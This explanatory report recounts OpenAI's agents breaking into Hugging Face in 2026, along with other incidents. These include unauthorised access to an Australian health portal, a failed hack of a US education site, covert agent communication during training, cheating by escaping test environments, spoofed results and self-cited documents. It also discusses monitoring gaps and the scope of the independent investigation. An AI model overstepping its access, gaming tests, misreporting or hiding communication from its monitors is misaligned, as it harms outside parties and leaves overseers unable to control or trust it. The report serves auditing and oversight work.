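Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the package server, but staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.

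On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The two companies therefore identified the attacker by comparing records, as an auditor would in a reconciliation; OpenAI's internal logs alone had not been enough.

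OpenAI had monitored chains of thought for some time, but mainly when its employees used coding agents, and much less in research work such as training and evaluation. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This implies that the warning signs were in the transcripts. When OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs, it found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training. In one training run that helped produce the main model in the attack, serious cases became more common as training went on.

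### Incidents found months later

OpenAI was still reviewing its old internal logs in September 2026 and expected the review to take months. One person briefed on the matter estimated that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by the middle of the month, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on 25 September. The number kept rising as staff worked through the logs.

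On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases of AI misbehaviour, at least two of them from May, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). In one, a model had put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source for its answer. OpenAI also promised to report future incidents even if they harmed nobody.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports another case, in which an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal. OpenAI discovered the access during a review of past activity and told the Australian government 30 days later.

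| Event in 2026 | Date | When OpenAI noticed or linked it to its agents | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

An auditor can build a table like this for any developer by asking for the dates of each event, its first alert and its first review by a person. Long delays suggest that the developer keeps logs without examining them. More logging would not solve this, and could make it worse by giving staff more to read.

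The last row shows that a quick alert isn't always enough. A person began reviewing the September incident three minutes after the monitor detected it, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Mediafax also reports that OpenAI found similar cases whose seriousness its monitor had underrated. In some, the agent's requests had reached outside services, but it was judged to have failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it wanted. An auditor who read only the alerts marked "severe" would have missed these cases, so it is worth also sampling those marked as harmless or failed.

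Outside reports can help auditors find incidents that are missing from a developer's logs. By late September, OpenAI, outside researchers and the Australian prime minister had together disclosed more than 15 incidents, according to The Straits Times. The research group Transluce reported that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. An auditor could check OpenAI's logs for each reported event. If the event clearly came from OpenAI's agents, the lack of an entry would be evidence of a gap in the logs, while an unopened entry would be evidence that OpenAI had recorded the event but not reviewed it.

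According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. Anthropic had also reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. These counts are hard to compare between companies, because a company that searches more of its logs will usually find more incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

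### The dispute over scope

Critics of the OpenAI investigation objected mainly to the company's control over it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that the team was too small, that its seven questions were too narrow and that it had no access to the main model. They also objected that the team used a model involved in the attack as a reader.

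One commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR needs the company's goodwill to take part in future investigations. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law require such access for serious incidents.

The reasons OpenAI gave mostly concerned confidentiality and time. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, to protect its intellectual property, while the researchers' private report had more than a hundred. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could say whether a redaction had removed anything important. They reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more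 data.

METR called the exercise an excellent precedent but acknowledged the pressure that critics described. Although its researchers stood by their conclusions, they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction.

The return visits reflect well on OpenAI. They raised the share of activity the researchers could examine from about 30% to more than 90%, and OpenAI's own repeat of the message test had helped confirm how much was missing. But OpenAI didn't have to invite the researchers back. If it hadn't done so, the published report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would probably have missed the spoofed results.

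The critics have a stronger case about the period the researchers examined. OpenAI's own report shows agents using a message board in May and taking over part of the company's infrastructure on 19 July, both outside that period. This limit is a more serious problem for completeness than the redactions, because the researchers could warn readers that OpenAI had removed text from their report but couldn't describe transcripts they never received.

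Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the limit either, because the researchers had already read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and those from May would have exposed similar kinds of secrets. The time needed to read such long transcripts is a better explanation. Even so, OpenAI could have run the same search on each week from April to July and told the researchers only how many transcripts matched. They could then have seen which weeks had similar activity and asked for a small random sample from each.
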